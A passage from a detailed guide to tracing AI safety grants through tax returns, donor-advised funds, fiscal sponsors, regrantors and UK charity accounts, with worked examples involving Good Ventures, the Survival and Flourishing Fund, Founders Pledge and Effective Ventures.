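|---|---|---|
| Schedule I | US organisations that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose | The account and adviser behind each grant |
| Schedule D, Part I | The number of DAFs and the totals paid in, paid out and held at year end | Figures for any single account |
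| Schedule B | At most, the size of large contributions | Contributors' names |

Schedule D has a separate column for similar funds that aren't donor-advised. A reader can compare the totals but can't tell which lines of Schedule I came from which kind of fund. For grants to foreign groups, Schedule F also leaves out the recipient's name, so neither the donor nor the recipient is public.

Sponsors also tend to combine grants. Grantable's *Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program* lists 24,269 grants in 2024, averaging $123,000. It also reports that Vanguard Charitable has distributed over $20 billion through 1.8 million grants since 1997, or about $11,000 each. Most of the difference is probably because one line on Schedule I can combine payments from many accounts to the same charity.

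The pooled totals are too large to help with any one grant:

| Sponsor | Period | Grants | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Philanthropic Trust | Year to June 2024 | $5.6 billion | $43.1 billion |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2024 | $3.2 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $3.0 billion | $22.2 billion |

The first row comes from National Philanthropic Trust's accounts, and the second from Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. Grantable wrongly labels the 2024 returns of Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable "Form 990-PF".

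### When a foundation pays a sponsor

When a private foundation pays a sponsor, the foundation's tax return lists the sponsor as the recipient. The final recipient appears only on the sponsor's return, among the grants made from other donors' funds.

Vanguard Charitable received $461.1 million from 103 grantmakers between 2022 and 2025, according to Grantable's *Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program* page on its incoming grants. The Davis Family Foundation gave the most, $137.3 million in three grants. That money may have nothing to do with AI safety, and it could still be in an account. Anyone tracing it would have to search more than 24,000 lines on Vanguard Charitable's 2024 return alone.

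The money may pass through more than one sponsor. Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* page lists incoming grants, including $100,000 from the Morgan Stanley Global Impact Funding Trust and $85,000 from a Goldman Sachs fund, and both of these funders are also sponsors. Each transfer adds another return to search, and adding up the grants on all the returns would count the same money more than once.

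Readers can look for signs of this on line 12 of Part VI-A of Form 990-PF, where a foundation reports whether it made payments to DAFs advised by the foundation or by a "disqualified person". Disqualified persons include the foundation's managers, its large contributors and their close relatives. If the foundation answers "Yes", it must attach a statement.

Good Ventures Foundation answered "No" for the year to June 2023, which rules out a transfer from the foundation to a fund that Tuna or Moskovitz advised. The foundation could still have given to a fund that only an outsider advised, and the couple could have given their own money to a DAF.

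The second exception is more important. If Moskovitz had given his $1.9 billion in securities to a sponsor instead of the foundation, the public would have seen only a rise in the sponsor's total contributions.

### Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

According to Forbes India, most of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving goes through Good Ventures and donor-advised funds, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends almost all of it. The magazine doesn't report how much goes through each route.

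Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2025 should allow a rough estimate of how much the couple gave through DAFs. Forbes India reports that they gave more than $600 million in "fiscal 2025". If that means the same 12 months, subtracting the grants Good Ventures paid would leave the amount that came from DAFs and any other payers. Good Ventures spent $377.4 million on charitable purposes the year before, so the remainder could be large.

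The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund" that organises applications and recommends which grants donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, should make. It has a donor-advised fund under its own name at Silicon Valley Community Foundation and occasionally uses other donor-advised funds. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, handles some grants, including those of SFF's Initiative Committee. SFF probably doesn't file a tax return in its own name.

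SFF's first money illustrates how many returns a reader may need. Tallinn donated to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to humanity. In 2019 BERI made a grant of about $2 million to start SFF. If that money went into SFF's DAF, the records would be as follows:

- BERI's return would include Tallinn's gifts in its total contributions, without his name in the public copy.
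- BERI's Schedule I would list Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the recipient of the $2 million.
- The community foundation's Schedule I would list the final recipients, but not SFF.

The grant list on SFF's own website marks 32 recommendations from 2019 and 2020, worth $2,882,000, as coming from "SFF DAF". For later rounds, the same column usually gives a donor's name, such as Tallinn's. This makes it easier to find out whose money it was, but the column no longer shows which organisation paid.

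Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main 2026 round. His share could come from Good Ventures, a DAF or somewhere else, so it may not appear on Good Ventures' tax return.

### Tracing grants to the Center for AI Safety

Searching by recipient is often the best way to find grants from donor-advised fund sponsors. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists 12 grants worth $13.0 million for 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures paid $9.2 million of this, and three sponsors paid another $2.8 million, or 22% of the total.

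| Sponsor | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023 | $1,455,200 | "Sciences" |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2024 | $1,050,540 | "Sciences" |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $216,000 | "For recipient's exempt purpose" |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | 2023 | $50,000 | "General support of mission" |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | 2024 | $50,000 | "General support of mission" |

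These are one site's readings of the returns, so they need to be confirmed on each sponsor's Schedule I. The quickest way is to search for the Center's EIN, 88-1751310. The newest return on ProPublica's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* page is for 2023, so the 2024 amount would have to come from the IRS's bulk files or the foundation itself.

Even if the figures are confirmed, some of the money may not have come from DAFs. Silicon Valley Community Foundation also makes grants of its own, and Schedule I doesn't separate those from DAF grants.

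The $13.0 million is also incomplete. Kindora lists a $1,096,000 grant from Founders Pledge to "Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc". Grantable's page for the Center omits this grant, although its *Founders Pledge Inc* page shows a $1.1 million grant to an organisation of that name among the funder's top ten for 2024. The longer name probably prevented a match. Including this grant raises the total to $14.1 million and the sponsors' share to 28%.

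There may be other grants from donor-advised funds. An AI-written summary on Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* names National Philanthropic Trust as a major funder, but the trust isn't on Grantable's list. Impala also gives the Center's revenue as $10.2 million for the "2024 filing year". If that means calendar 2024, the grants found for that year, including the one from Founders Pledge, make up only about a third of the revenue. Some of the rest may be gifts from individuals, or payments that Good Ventures reported on a later return.

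### Matching the money to a published list

SFF is an obvious place to look for an explanation of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation grants. It has an account there and publishes its recommendations. For 2023 and 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these for the Center for AI Safety:

| Round | Amount |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $22,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | $909,000 |
| 2024 main round | $1,146,000 |
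| 2024 round on hardware safeguards for AI chips | $22,000 |
| 2024 Initiative Committee, two grants | $1,300,000 |

None of these amounts matches either of the community foundation's payments. The two 2023 recommendations total $931,000, which would leave $524,200 of that year's payment unexplained. If the $909,000 arrived in early 2024 instead, it would leave $141,540 of the 2024 payment unexplained.

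This doesn't rule out SFF as a source, because the community foundation may have combined SFF's money with grants from other accounts. Another possible source is the DAF that the Lightcone Foundation set up there with $10 million in 2022. Tallinn was a director of that foundation, but there is no evidence that its DAF paid the Center.

Founders Pledge's grants match SFF's list much more closely. The comparison below uses Kindora's amounts. Kindora labels the grants 2025, but Grantable dates them to 2024, the year of the newest return on ProPublica.

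| Recipient | Founders Pledge paid | SFF recommended in its 2024 main round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | $538,000 | None |
| Brown University | $326,000 | $326,000 | None |
| Basis Research Institute | $296,000 | $296,000 | None |
| University of Rhode Island Foundation | $163,000 | $163,000 | None |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,096,000 | $1,146,000 | $50,000 |
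| Alignment Research Center | $147,000 | $197,000 | $50,000 |
| METR | $184,000 | $204,000 | $20,000 |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $103,000 | $113,000 | $10,000 |

Four exact matches on such unusual amounts are very unlikely to be a coincidence. They suggest that Founders Pledge paid many of the grants from SFF's 2024 round, for which SFF names Tallinn as the source. In the other rows, the amounts differ by round numbers, which could be money that recipients had already received by another route.

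On this reading, the $1,096,000 that Founders Pledge paid the Center for AI Safety was probably Tallinn's money. This is an inference, since neither organisation's list confirms it. The Center or SFF could confirm it or rule it out by naming the payer.

The match isn't perfect. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, received $726,000 from Founders Pledge, $140,000 more than SFF recommended. The extra money may have come from other Founders Pledge members.

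A single match on a round number is much weaker evidence. Founders Pledge paid RAND exactly $1,000,000, and SFF lists the same amount for RAND in its 2025 round. But Founders Pledge reported its payment for 2024, so the two are probably unrelated. Comparing amounts for several recipients and checking that the dates fit is better.

The $2.7 million from Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable remains unexplained. It is more than the Founders Pledge grant and OpenAI's $333,333 grant combined.

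### The Founders Pledge purpose field

Kindora's page lists 50 Founders Pledge grants, all with the purpose "fund charitable activities". The recipients include the Center for AI Safety, the Clean Air Task Force and the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, so readers can't use the stated purpose to tell AI grants from grants for other causes.

The keyword rule that found 43 AI-related lines on Good Ventures' return would find none here. A search of the recipients' names for "AI", "artificial intelligence" or "alignment" finds six grants worth $3,003,304, but misses Palisade Research, METR and MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. Including grants to those three raises the total by about half, to $4,497,304.

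Some recipients can't be classified by name. Founders Pledge paid $804,000 to Players Philanthropy Fund and $741,500 to Ashgro, both of which receive money for other groups' projects. A useful purpose field would show which projects the money was for.

Founders Pledge's own records have also become less open. It filed as a private foundation up to 2023 and as a public charity with DAFs for 2024, so its earlier returns should list large contributors, but the public copy of the 2024 return normally won't. Contributions rose from $34.5 million to $142.8 million at the same time. The 2023 contributor list is the place to look for any gift from Tallinn that year.

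A pledge to give in the future doesn't appear on a tax return until someone pays it. Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* reports that, as of March 2026, the organization's members had pledged over $12 billion and donated more than $1.8 billion.

### Proposed rules and bills

In November 2023, the Treasury proposed rules that would define which accounts count as DAFs and who counts as an adviser, and would widen the range of payments on which a sponsor can owe tax. Sponsors objected in particular to treating some donors' investment advisers as fund advisers, which could make the advisers' fees taxable. The rules aren't binding until the Treasury issues a final version, so a reader in 2026 can check the Federal Register for one. The proposal wouldn't require sponsors to publish which account paid for a grant.

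The main attempt in Congress to speed up payouts was the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, which Senators Angus King and Chuck Grassley introduced in June 2021. With some exceptions, it would have let donors keep the immediate deduction only if their money left the fund within 15 years. It would also have limited private foundations' ability to count gifts to DAFs towards their required payout. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

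Sponsors often answer calls for a minimum payout by pointing to how much they already give away. National Philanthropic Trust's grants in the year to June 2024 equaled 19% of its assets at the start of the year, nearly four times the 5% rate for private foundations. Silicon Valley Community Foundation's donors gave out nearly $4.6 billion in 2023, up from $2.6 billion in 2022, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024). This increase is uncertain because the foundation's 2022 return shows expenses of $4.2 billion, so the two sources may be counting different things.

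Critics reply that an average can hide accounts that pay out nothing for years. They also point out that a transfer from one sponsor to another counts as a grant, even though no working charity has received the money. Schedule D has no figures for individual accounts, so it can't settle the argument.

Sponsors also defend anonymity because some donors want to avoid publicity for religious reasons, and others fear harassment or many requests for money. They warn that people might give less if their names became public. Donors who want recognition can already let the sponsor tell the recipient their names.

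Critics answer that a donor who sets up a private foundation also gets a tax deduction, but has to accept disclosure in return. A very rich donor can avoid disclosure by choosing a DAF. As a compromise, sponsors could report each account's contributions and grants under a number instead of a name. This would show which accounts were inactive and which grants came from the same account, although a large or unusual grant might still reveal the donor's identity.

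As with Schedule B, the critics' case in AI safety is strongest when the donor is very large or has a stake in an AI company. A size threshold for disclosure would solve most of the problem without exposing small donors.

The issue is likely to grow. Fortune (2026) argues that most newly rich AI donors will end up with a DAF, because it is the option the financial industry is ready to offer them. If that is right, sponsors will pay a growing share of AI safety grants, and the public returns will name fewer of the people behind them.

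## Following money through fiscal sponsors, regrantors and universities

A grant often goes to one organisation while another group does the work. Many AI safety projects are research centres at a university or teams inside a larger charity, and a foundation has to pay someone who can legally accept the money. The foundation's tax return lists the payee, so a reader has to work out where the money went next.

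### Fiscal sponsors

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and spends money for a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own. The project can start work without its own IRS approval, and donors can still deduct their gifts. The sponsor usually keeps a small percentage as a fee.

Some sponsored projects are legally part of the sponsor, which employs their staff. The sponsor reports their spending within its own totals for salaries, rent and other costs, so no filing shows a second grant. Other projects are separate organisations, and the sponsor's Schedule I may list the grants it passes on to them.

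Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 has several lines of this kind:

| Payee | Purpose on the return | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Epoch's work on AI-related topics | $1,960,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Lightcone project and team | $500,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Work related to misalignment in language models | $463,693 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | Database on AI incidents | $100,000 |

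The line for Epoch is the clearest because it gives both the project and the subject. The Lightcone line gives only a name, so a reader has to know that Lightcone is the team behind the online forum LessWrong. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, also received $350,000 in general support and $11,140 for an AI safety fellowship. Lightcone's money was 58% of the total, so crediting the full amount to the Center would misrepresent both groups' funding.

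The line about misalignment, by contrast, gives the subject but not the group. Players Philanthropy Fund is a Maryland charity that sponsors many unrelated projects. Its seven lines on the return total $1,476,463, more than half of which was for starting new animal charities. A search by payee would find the sponsor but not the project. The best clue is the amount, $463,693, which is unusual enough to look for in announcements and grant databases.

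A project may also have more than one sponsor. The return lists payments of $979,080 to AI Safety Support, an Australian organisation, and $45,344 to Rethink Charity in Virginia, both for "alignment theory research". They could be for one programme or two similar ones. Searching by purpose finds both lines, including one that a search by payee could miss.

### When the purpose omits the project

Three of the grants on Longview's 2024 return, as copied by Siviq, list exactly the same purpose, research and collaboration on AI governance in Europe. Two of the recipients, Rethink Priorities and Players Philanthropy Fund, received $270,000 between them. Both also house other groups' projects, and the return doesn't show which team did the work. The identical wording suggests a joint programme, although Longview may have reused a description.

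The gap is much larger on Good Ventures' return. It lists grants of $5,500,000 and $5,925,000 to Effective Ventures Foundation in Oxford, and gives the purpose only as "general support". This charity (EV UK) and its US counterpart (EV US) have housed many projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some worked on AI and others on poverty or animal welfare. The $11.4 million could have supported any of these projects or the charity's central office, so it is best left unclassified.

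Sites can also assign such a grant to the wrong charity. Cause IQ's page for EV US includes a $5,925,000 grant from Good Ventures, but the return lists that amount under the Oxford charity.

The two charities' former names add to the confusion. EV UK's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* confirms that EV US was formerly Centre for Effective Altruism USA, and that EV UK was formerly Centre for Effective Altruism. Good Ventures used all four names in the same year:

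| Charity | Name on Good Ventures' return | Lines | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV UK | Effective Ventures Foundation | 16 | $30,321,184 |
| EV UK | Centre for Effective Altruism | 3 | $151,545 |
| EV US | Effective Ventures Foundation USA | 5 | $4,884,384 |
| EV US | Centre for Effective Altruism USA | 4 | $13,630,332 |
| Total | | 28 | $48,987,445 |

Together the two charities received 15% of all the grants Good Ventures paid. A reader who searched for only one name would miss at least $18.7 million.

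### Tracing a grant to a regrantor

A regrantor is an organisation that receives grants to pass on to recipients it selects. One example is EA Funds, which both Effective Ventures charities have housed. It includes the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety among other things, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports groups that build the effective altruism movement.

Good Ventures' return has four lines for these two funds:

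| Payee | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| EV UK | $1,500,000 and $650,000 | $2,150,000 |
| EV US | $1,650,000 and $2,070,000 | $3,720,000 |
| Both | | $5,870,000 |

These four lines each name both funds, so the return doesn't show how much was for the Long-Term Future Fund. A fifth line, $4,929,000 to EV US under its old name, is for the Infrastructure Fund alone and brings the regranting total to $10,799,000.

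There are three places to look for the onward grants.

EV US has the same fiscal year as Good Ventures, which makes their returns easier to match. Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc* shows 60 grants worth $9.5 million on EV US's return for the year to June 2024. The percentage changes it gives from the previous year imply that EV US made about 89 grants worth $15.6 million in the year to June 2023.

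Schedule I has no column for the internal fund behind each grant. It also doesn't name individual recipients, which matters because the Long-Term Future Fund often supports researchers directly. Grants made up less than a quarter of the $42.6 million in total expenses that ProPublica shows for EV US in the year to June 2024. The rest presumably went mainly to the projects that EV US housed.

The EV UK accounts that match Good Ventures' return are those for the year to June 2023. EV UK (2023) does not combine the charity's figures with EV US's, because EV UK stopped being EV US's sole member in December 2022, so a reader has to check both charities.

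The later accounts list many of the institutions that received grants, but don't show which fund chose them. Two AI safety groups are listed for the year to June 2024: the Alignment Research Center (£173,196) and FAR AI (£78,717). The accounts also combine all of EA Funds' grantmaking in one line. In the year to June 2025, EA Funds received £1.7 million and spent £2.6 million, so its balance fell from £4.9 million to £4.0 million. That balance would cover about 18 months of spending at the same rate, so a donation could be held for a long time before it is granted.

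The accounts may also record an onward grant before the charity pays it. EV UK records a grant as soon as it has led the recipient to expect the money. On 1 July 2023, it owed £2.7 million in grants it had already recorded, and it paid nearly all of this over the next 12 months.

EA Funds lists its grants publicly on its website, arranged by fund. This list is the most useful source for separating AI safety grants from the rest, but it covers money from all donors, so you can't use it to tell which grants Good Ventures' money paid for.

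One can therefore accurately report that Good Ventures gave $5.87 million to the two funds, but not that it gave that amount to AI safety. A reader who needs a figure for AI safety could multiply the $5.87 million by the share of the funds' published payouts that went to AI safety, and should call the result an estimate.

The payee may change for newer grants. EA Funds was due to merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism, another project inside EV UK, on 1 July 2025. EV UK expects to close in 2026 or later, once its projects have moved to new organisations.

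### Manifund and Longview

Manifund is a website where donors fund projects directly or give budgets to regrantors, individuals with experience in a field. The charity behind it is legally named Manifold for Charity, so searching returns for "Manifund" could miss it. For small grants, Manifund's project pages are more useful than the charity's return because they usually show who received the money and who recommended it.

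Longview Philanthropy USA makes grants and advises donors. In 2024 it raised $10.0 million, paid $1.3 million in grants and ended the year with $6.7 million in net assets. Most of the money it raised had therefore not reached another organisation by then.

Longview also spent $777,925 on its advisory work, which includes recommending grants for wealthy donors to make. If a donor pays a recommended recipient directly, the grant won't appear on Longview's return, but it may appear on the return of the donor's foundation or donor-advised fund sponsor.

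The records of Longview's own funding are also split between EV US, EV UK and Longview's US charity. Good Ventures paid EV US for Longview's AI policy work in the year to June 2023, before Longview's US charity had any income. EV UK also had a Longview fund, although it was empty at the start and end of the year to June 2025. A full search needs all three organisations' records, including EV UK's earlier accounts.

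### Double counting and the netting rule

Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a regrantor, which passes on $900,000 to research groups and keeps $100,000 for its costs. Both organisations correctly report the grants they made. Adding the grants on the two returns gives $1.9 million, although the foundation provided only $1 million.

| Question | Amount |
|---|---|
| How much do the two returns add up to? | $1,900,000 |
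| How much did the foundation provide? | $1,000,000 |
| How much reached the research groups? | $900,000 |

The last figure is usually the best one for a total of grants to working groups. The rule for calculating it is:

Net total = all grants on the returns − payments for regranting between organisations whose returns are in the total

In the example, this is $1.9 million minus $1 million, or $900,000. The rule also works if the regrantor has other donors. If it receives another $500,000 from individuals and passes on $1.4 million, the grants on the returns add up to $2.4 million, and subtracting the foundation's $1 million leaves a net total of $1.4 million. Counting only the foundation's grant would miss the individuals' money.

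Only money meant for regranting should be subtracted from the total. Good Ventures paid the two Effective Ventures charities $49.0 million, but the lines that name a regranting fund add up to $10.8 million. Much of the rest was for offices, staff and projects, which the charities record as ordinary expenses, so subtracting the full $49.0 million would remove that support from the total. The $11.4 million in general support is harder to classify because some of it may also have funded grants.

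The rule has two other limits:

- If the regrantor's onward grants aren't in the total, leave the original grant in. Otherwise the money disappears.
- If the regrantor pays in a later year, a one-year total will be too low. In the example, the net total would be zero in the first year and $900,000 in the second. Adding up several years reduces this problem.

Payments between related charities need the same check. EV UK made £13.4 million in grants in the year to June 2025, but £1.75 million of this went to EV US, which is part of the same group. Another £5.2 million went to Giving What We Can UK and Non-Trivial, which appear to be the new homes of projects that EV UK used to run. Together these payments made up more than half of the total, so counting all of it as new support would greatly overstate what EV UK gave to outsiders.

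### Universities

A research centre at a university is usually not a separate legal organisation, so the university is the payee. On Good Ventures' return, the purpose column shows how much of a university's grant money was for AI. The table uses the same AI terms as the earlier keyword search.

| University | All grants | Grants with an AI term | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $10,450,976 | $6,020,919 | 58% |
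| Berkeley | $7,391,965 | $2,123,236 | 29% |
| Stanford | $3,798,262 | $1,500,000 | 39% |
| New York University | $2,737,920 | $1,965,795 | 72% |

Less than half of the money for these four universities is in grants whose stated purpose includes an AI term, so counting every grant to them would more than double the AI total. But some grants with vague purposes may also be relevant, such as $154,000 for research in Stanford's computer science department.

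A private university files one Form 990 for the whole institution, so the return doesn't list a research centre's grants or spending separately. The grants are included in the university's total contributions, and the spending is included in its salaries and other costs. The return also doesn't show how much of a particular grant the university kept for overheads.

Schedule I is the main exception. It should list any part of a grant that a university passes to another US organisation, unless the payment is very small. These entries can reveal a research partner, but they are another place where the same money can be counted twice.

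There may be even less to search for state universities, because many don't file Form 990. The centre's annual reports are a better source, as is a request under the state's public records law, which may produce the grant agreement.

Many universities have a separate foundation that accepts gifts for them, so a search should include both names. Good Ventures paid the University of Illinois Foundation $80,000 for a project on AI safety and alignment and $375,000 for the benchmarks project. It paid both the University of Washington and its foundation. A foreign university may also have a US charity, such as The University of Queensland in America, which has an address in Washington, DC.

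A centre can even receive money through a university and an outside charity in the same year. Good Ventures funded the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, by two routes:

| Payee | Amount |
|---|---|
| University of Oxford | $2,382,185 |
| EV UK | $2,506,291 |
| Total | $4,888,476 |

Searching only for the university would find less than half of this support.

### What UK charity accounts add

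US public charities don't name foreign recipients on Schedule F, so the recipient's own accounts may be the best place to find a matching record of the grant. The Charity Commission's online register has accounts for all but the smallest charities in England and Wales.

UK accounts can be more useful than a US return for a charity that houses several projects, because they may show a separate balance for each one. EV UK's accounts for the year to June 2025 include three projects with work on AI:

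| Project | Left EV UK | Spending that year | Balance at 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 15 November 2024 | £1,402,609 | None |
| Forethought, a research group | 28 February 2025 | £380,550 | £153,495 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 31 March 2025 | £5,064,002 | £994,653 |

The dates show when to start looking for each project under a new organisation. According to the balances, EV UK still held money for two of the projects after they had left.

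A project can change its work as well as its legal home. Good Ventures' return lists $348,993 for Forethought as support for "global priorities research", with no mention of AI. By the year to June 2025, Forethought was working on how to manage a transition to superintelligent AI. A reader shouldn't use this later work to classify the earlier grant.

The income figures in EV UK's accounts don't measure donations, because EV UK deducts charges for central services from the income of each fund. For example, EV UK lists income of minus £18,010 for 80,000 Hours, even though the project spent over £5 million. For the Global Priorities Institute, the figure is minus £487,802, while spending was only £4,213. Such a large reduction may also include returned money, but the accounts don't explain it.

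Currency conversion makes exact matching harder. A grant in dollars will usually appear in pounds in a UK recipient's accounts, at the exchange rate on the day of the transaction. In one case, EV UK paid the University of Cambridge in pounds when it had meant to pay the same number of dollars. The university returned the excess, so EV UK's accounts for the year to June 2024 show a grant of minus £41,349.

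The accounts also leave out many recipients' names. In the year to June 2025, EV UK granted £756,219 to 224 individuals it didn't name, and reported another £1.2 million of small grants to institutions as a single line.

The accounts name Open Philanthropy as the source of most of EV UK's funding but don't give the amount. Good Ventures probably paid most of that money.

UK accounts can come out sooner than the matching US return. EV UK's auditor signed these accounts on 6 February 2026, more than three months before the extended deadline for Good Ventures' return for the same year.

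### The receiving charity field

The best way to connect a project to its payee is a list that gives both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list has one column for the organisation that the grant supports and another headed "Receiving Charity". Two entries from its 2026 round show the difference:

| Organisation | Receiving charity | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | Principles of Intelligence | $37,000 and $166,000 |
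| 9th International Conference for Applied Category Theory | Tallinn University of Technology | $4,000 and $26,000 |

A search of tax returns for the Agent Foundations Field Network would probably find nothing. The method is instead:

1. Find the project on the list and write down its receiving charity.
2. Look up the charity's EIN, if it is a US organisation.
3. Search the likely payers' returns for that EIN or name.
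4. Compare the amount and year, and check whether the charity received money for other projects in the same round.

The two amounts in each row probably correspond to the two funders named beside them, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. If so, the payments could come from different organisations, so it is worth searching for $37,000 and $166,000 separately as well as for the $203,000 total. The conference grant may be harder to find, because a US public charity wouldn't name a university in Estonia on its return.

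The last step matters because a payer may combine several grants to one sponsor. The 2024 grants from Founders Pledge to Players Philanthropy Fund and Ashgro may be examples. For each sponsor, a reader could add up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 recommendations that list it as the receiving charity, then compare the total with the grant. A close match would suggest, but not prove, which projects the money was for.

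The same test could help with a $1,097,000 grant from Founders Pledge that Cause IQ lists for EV US. Cause IQ added the grant in November 2024, so the recommendations from 2023 are a good place to start. The receiving charity field shows only where the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the money to go, so the payer's return is still needed to confirm the payment.

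## Checking filings against funders' own grant databases

Each funder sets its own rules for what goes into its grant database, so those rules are worth reading before comparing the database with a tax return.

### What Coefficient Giving includes

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of the organisation's funds has its own database listing the "vast majority" of the grants it has made. Entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, though the organisation sometimes waits for the recipient to announce it first. Some entries group similar grants, so one entry can correspond to several lines on a tax return.

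In rare cases, Coefficient Giving leaves a grant out of its database because publishing it could put the recipient at risk or make its work much less effective. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an earlier version of the rules, gives examples. A recipient may live in a country whose government targets people who run charitable projects, or may work on a contentious political issue where opponents could use the information. Some recipients ask for privacy.

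Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky (2016), gives two more reasons in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*: people might misinterpret a grant, and opponents might harass the funder. He gave AI risk as an example of an area where misunderstandings could arise, because some people would see the funder as alarmist and others as obsessed with technology. In the most sensitive cases, Open Philanthropy would hold back even the date, amount and recipient until it had decided how to explain the grant.

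Karnofsky also argued that explaining every grant in detail took too much time. Two blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours. This is a good reason to keep entries short, but funders can still list every grant, since publishing a date, an amount and a name takes very little time.

Some payments may be missing from a funder's database even when they aren't sensitive. Open Philanthropy typically didn't publish contracts, though it made an exception for one worth about $22,400 with a Japanese consultancy. Good Ventures' $690,000 payment to Rethink Priorities for consulting may therefore have no entry. Karnofsky also noted that staff sometimes advised Good Ventures on grants outside Open Philanthropy's focus areas and didn't include those grants in the database.

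The rules have changed several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy stops explaining most grants in depth and gives many of them only a basic entry |
| August 2017 | It stops disclosing its relationships with recipients by default and removes most of the old disclosures |
| 2023 | It leaves most individuals' names out of new entries and removes some from older ones |
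| Mid-2025 | It stops writing a short summary for most grants |

Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* shows the first change by describing in-depth explanations as the earlier default. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* shows the second and gives the privacy of staff and recipients as one of the reasons.

All four changes reduced what a reader can learn from an entry. The promise to list grants has changed less, from "almost all" under the old name to the "vast majority" now. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, written for grant recipients, says the organisation adds basic information about all grants "by default". None of these statements gives a percentage, so a reader can't work out from them how many grants are missing.

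### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Future of Life Institute

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list contains recommendations, which can differ from the payments. Several 2024 grants from Founders Pledge seem to have differed from what was recommended.

The Future of Life Institute's published accounts give only a total for grants, so a reader can use them to check the total on the institute's tax return but not the individual grants listed there.

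### The matching procedure

According to DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, the downloadable version of Open Philanthropy's database had five fields: the grant's title, the organisation, the focus area, the amount and the date. It did not include the paying entity or the length of the grant. Good Ventures' return has no award dates or focus areas for most grants. Only the recipient and the amount are in both sources, and these can differ.

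The tolerances below are rules of thumb:

| Field | Best match | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The same legal organisation | A former name, a fiscal sponsor, or the university that houses the project |
| Amount | The same to the dollar | None for a single payment in dollars; about 10% for an award in another currency |
| Date | An award date within the return's fiscal year | Six months either side for a single payment; the length of the grant for instalments |
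| Purpose | The same project or subject | "General support" on the return is compatible with almost any entry |

The date needs a margin both before and after it because the database can give a date later than the payment, as it does for one of the grants to RAND.

For each line on the return:

1. Search the database for the exact amount, then check the payee. An unusual amount such as $4,025,729 is strong evidence by itself. A round amount needs support from the date and purpose as well.
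2. Look for a larger award to the same payee. Add the line to payments on earlier and later returns, and to the list of grants approved for future payment, to see whether they make up the award.
3. Add up smaller awards to the same payee. They may equal the line if the payer combined them.
4. Search for the project's name and the purpose, without the payee. This can find a grant that went through a sponsor.
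5. Check whether a grouped entry covers the line.
6. Record the grant as absent only if all these searches fail.

The third step matters most with sponsors of donor-advised funds, which often combine payments. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to Epoch in 2025, one of $4,132,488 for general support and one of $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a test of AI systems' mathematical ability. A sponsor that paid both could report them as a single line of $4,202,488, which a search for either amount would miss.

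### Eleven lines from Good Ventures' return

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to 11 AI-related payments on Good Ventures Foundation's return for the year to June 2023. The payments total $75,851,305, or 24% of the amount the foundation paid in grants that year. "Open" means that a reader still has to look up the grant in the database, not that it is missing from the database.

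| Payee | Amount on the return | Database entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, for CSET | $17,890,000 | $38,920,000 over three years and $55,000,000 over five | Probably split |
| RAND | $10,500,000 | $10,500,000 | Same amount, different purpose and a later date |
| RAND | $5,500,000 | $5,500,000 | Same amount, different purpose |
| RAND | $666,667 | Probably one award of $2,000,000 | Split on the returns; entry open |
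| RAND | $10,000,000 | Not either of the two gifts above | Open |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11,837,990 | Look for the exact amount | Open |
| Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | Look for the exact amount | Open |
| Center for AI Safety | $4,025,729 | Look for the exact amount | Open |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $6,020,919 | Look for an award from before July 2023 on trends in AI and computing | Open |
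| Redwood Research | $3,000,000 | Look for an award for a shared office | Open |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | Look for the exact amount | Open |

Only three lines in the table, one for CSET and two for RAND, can be compared with a specific entry in a funder's database. They account for $33.9 million, or 45% of the table's total, and none matches its entry on all four fields.

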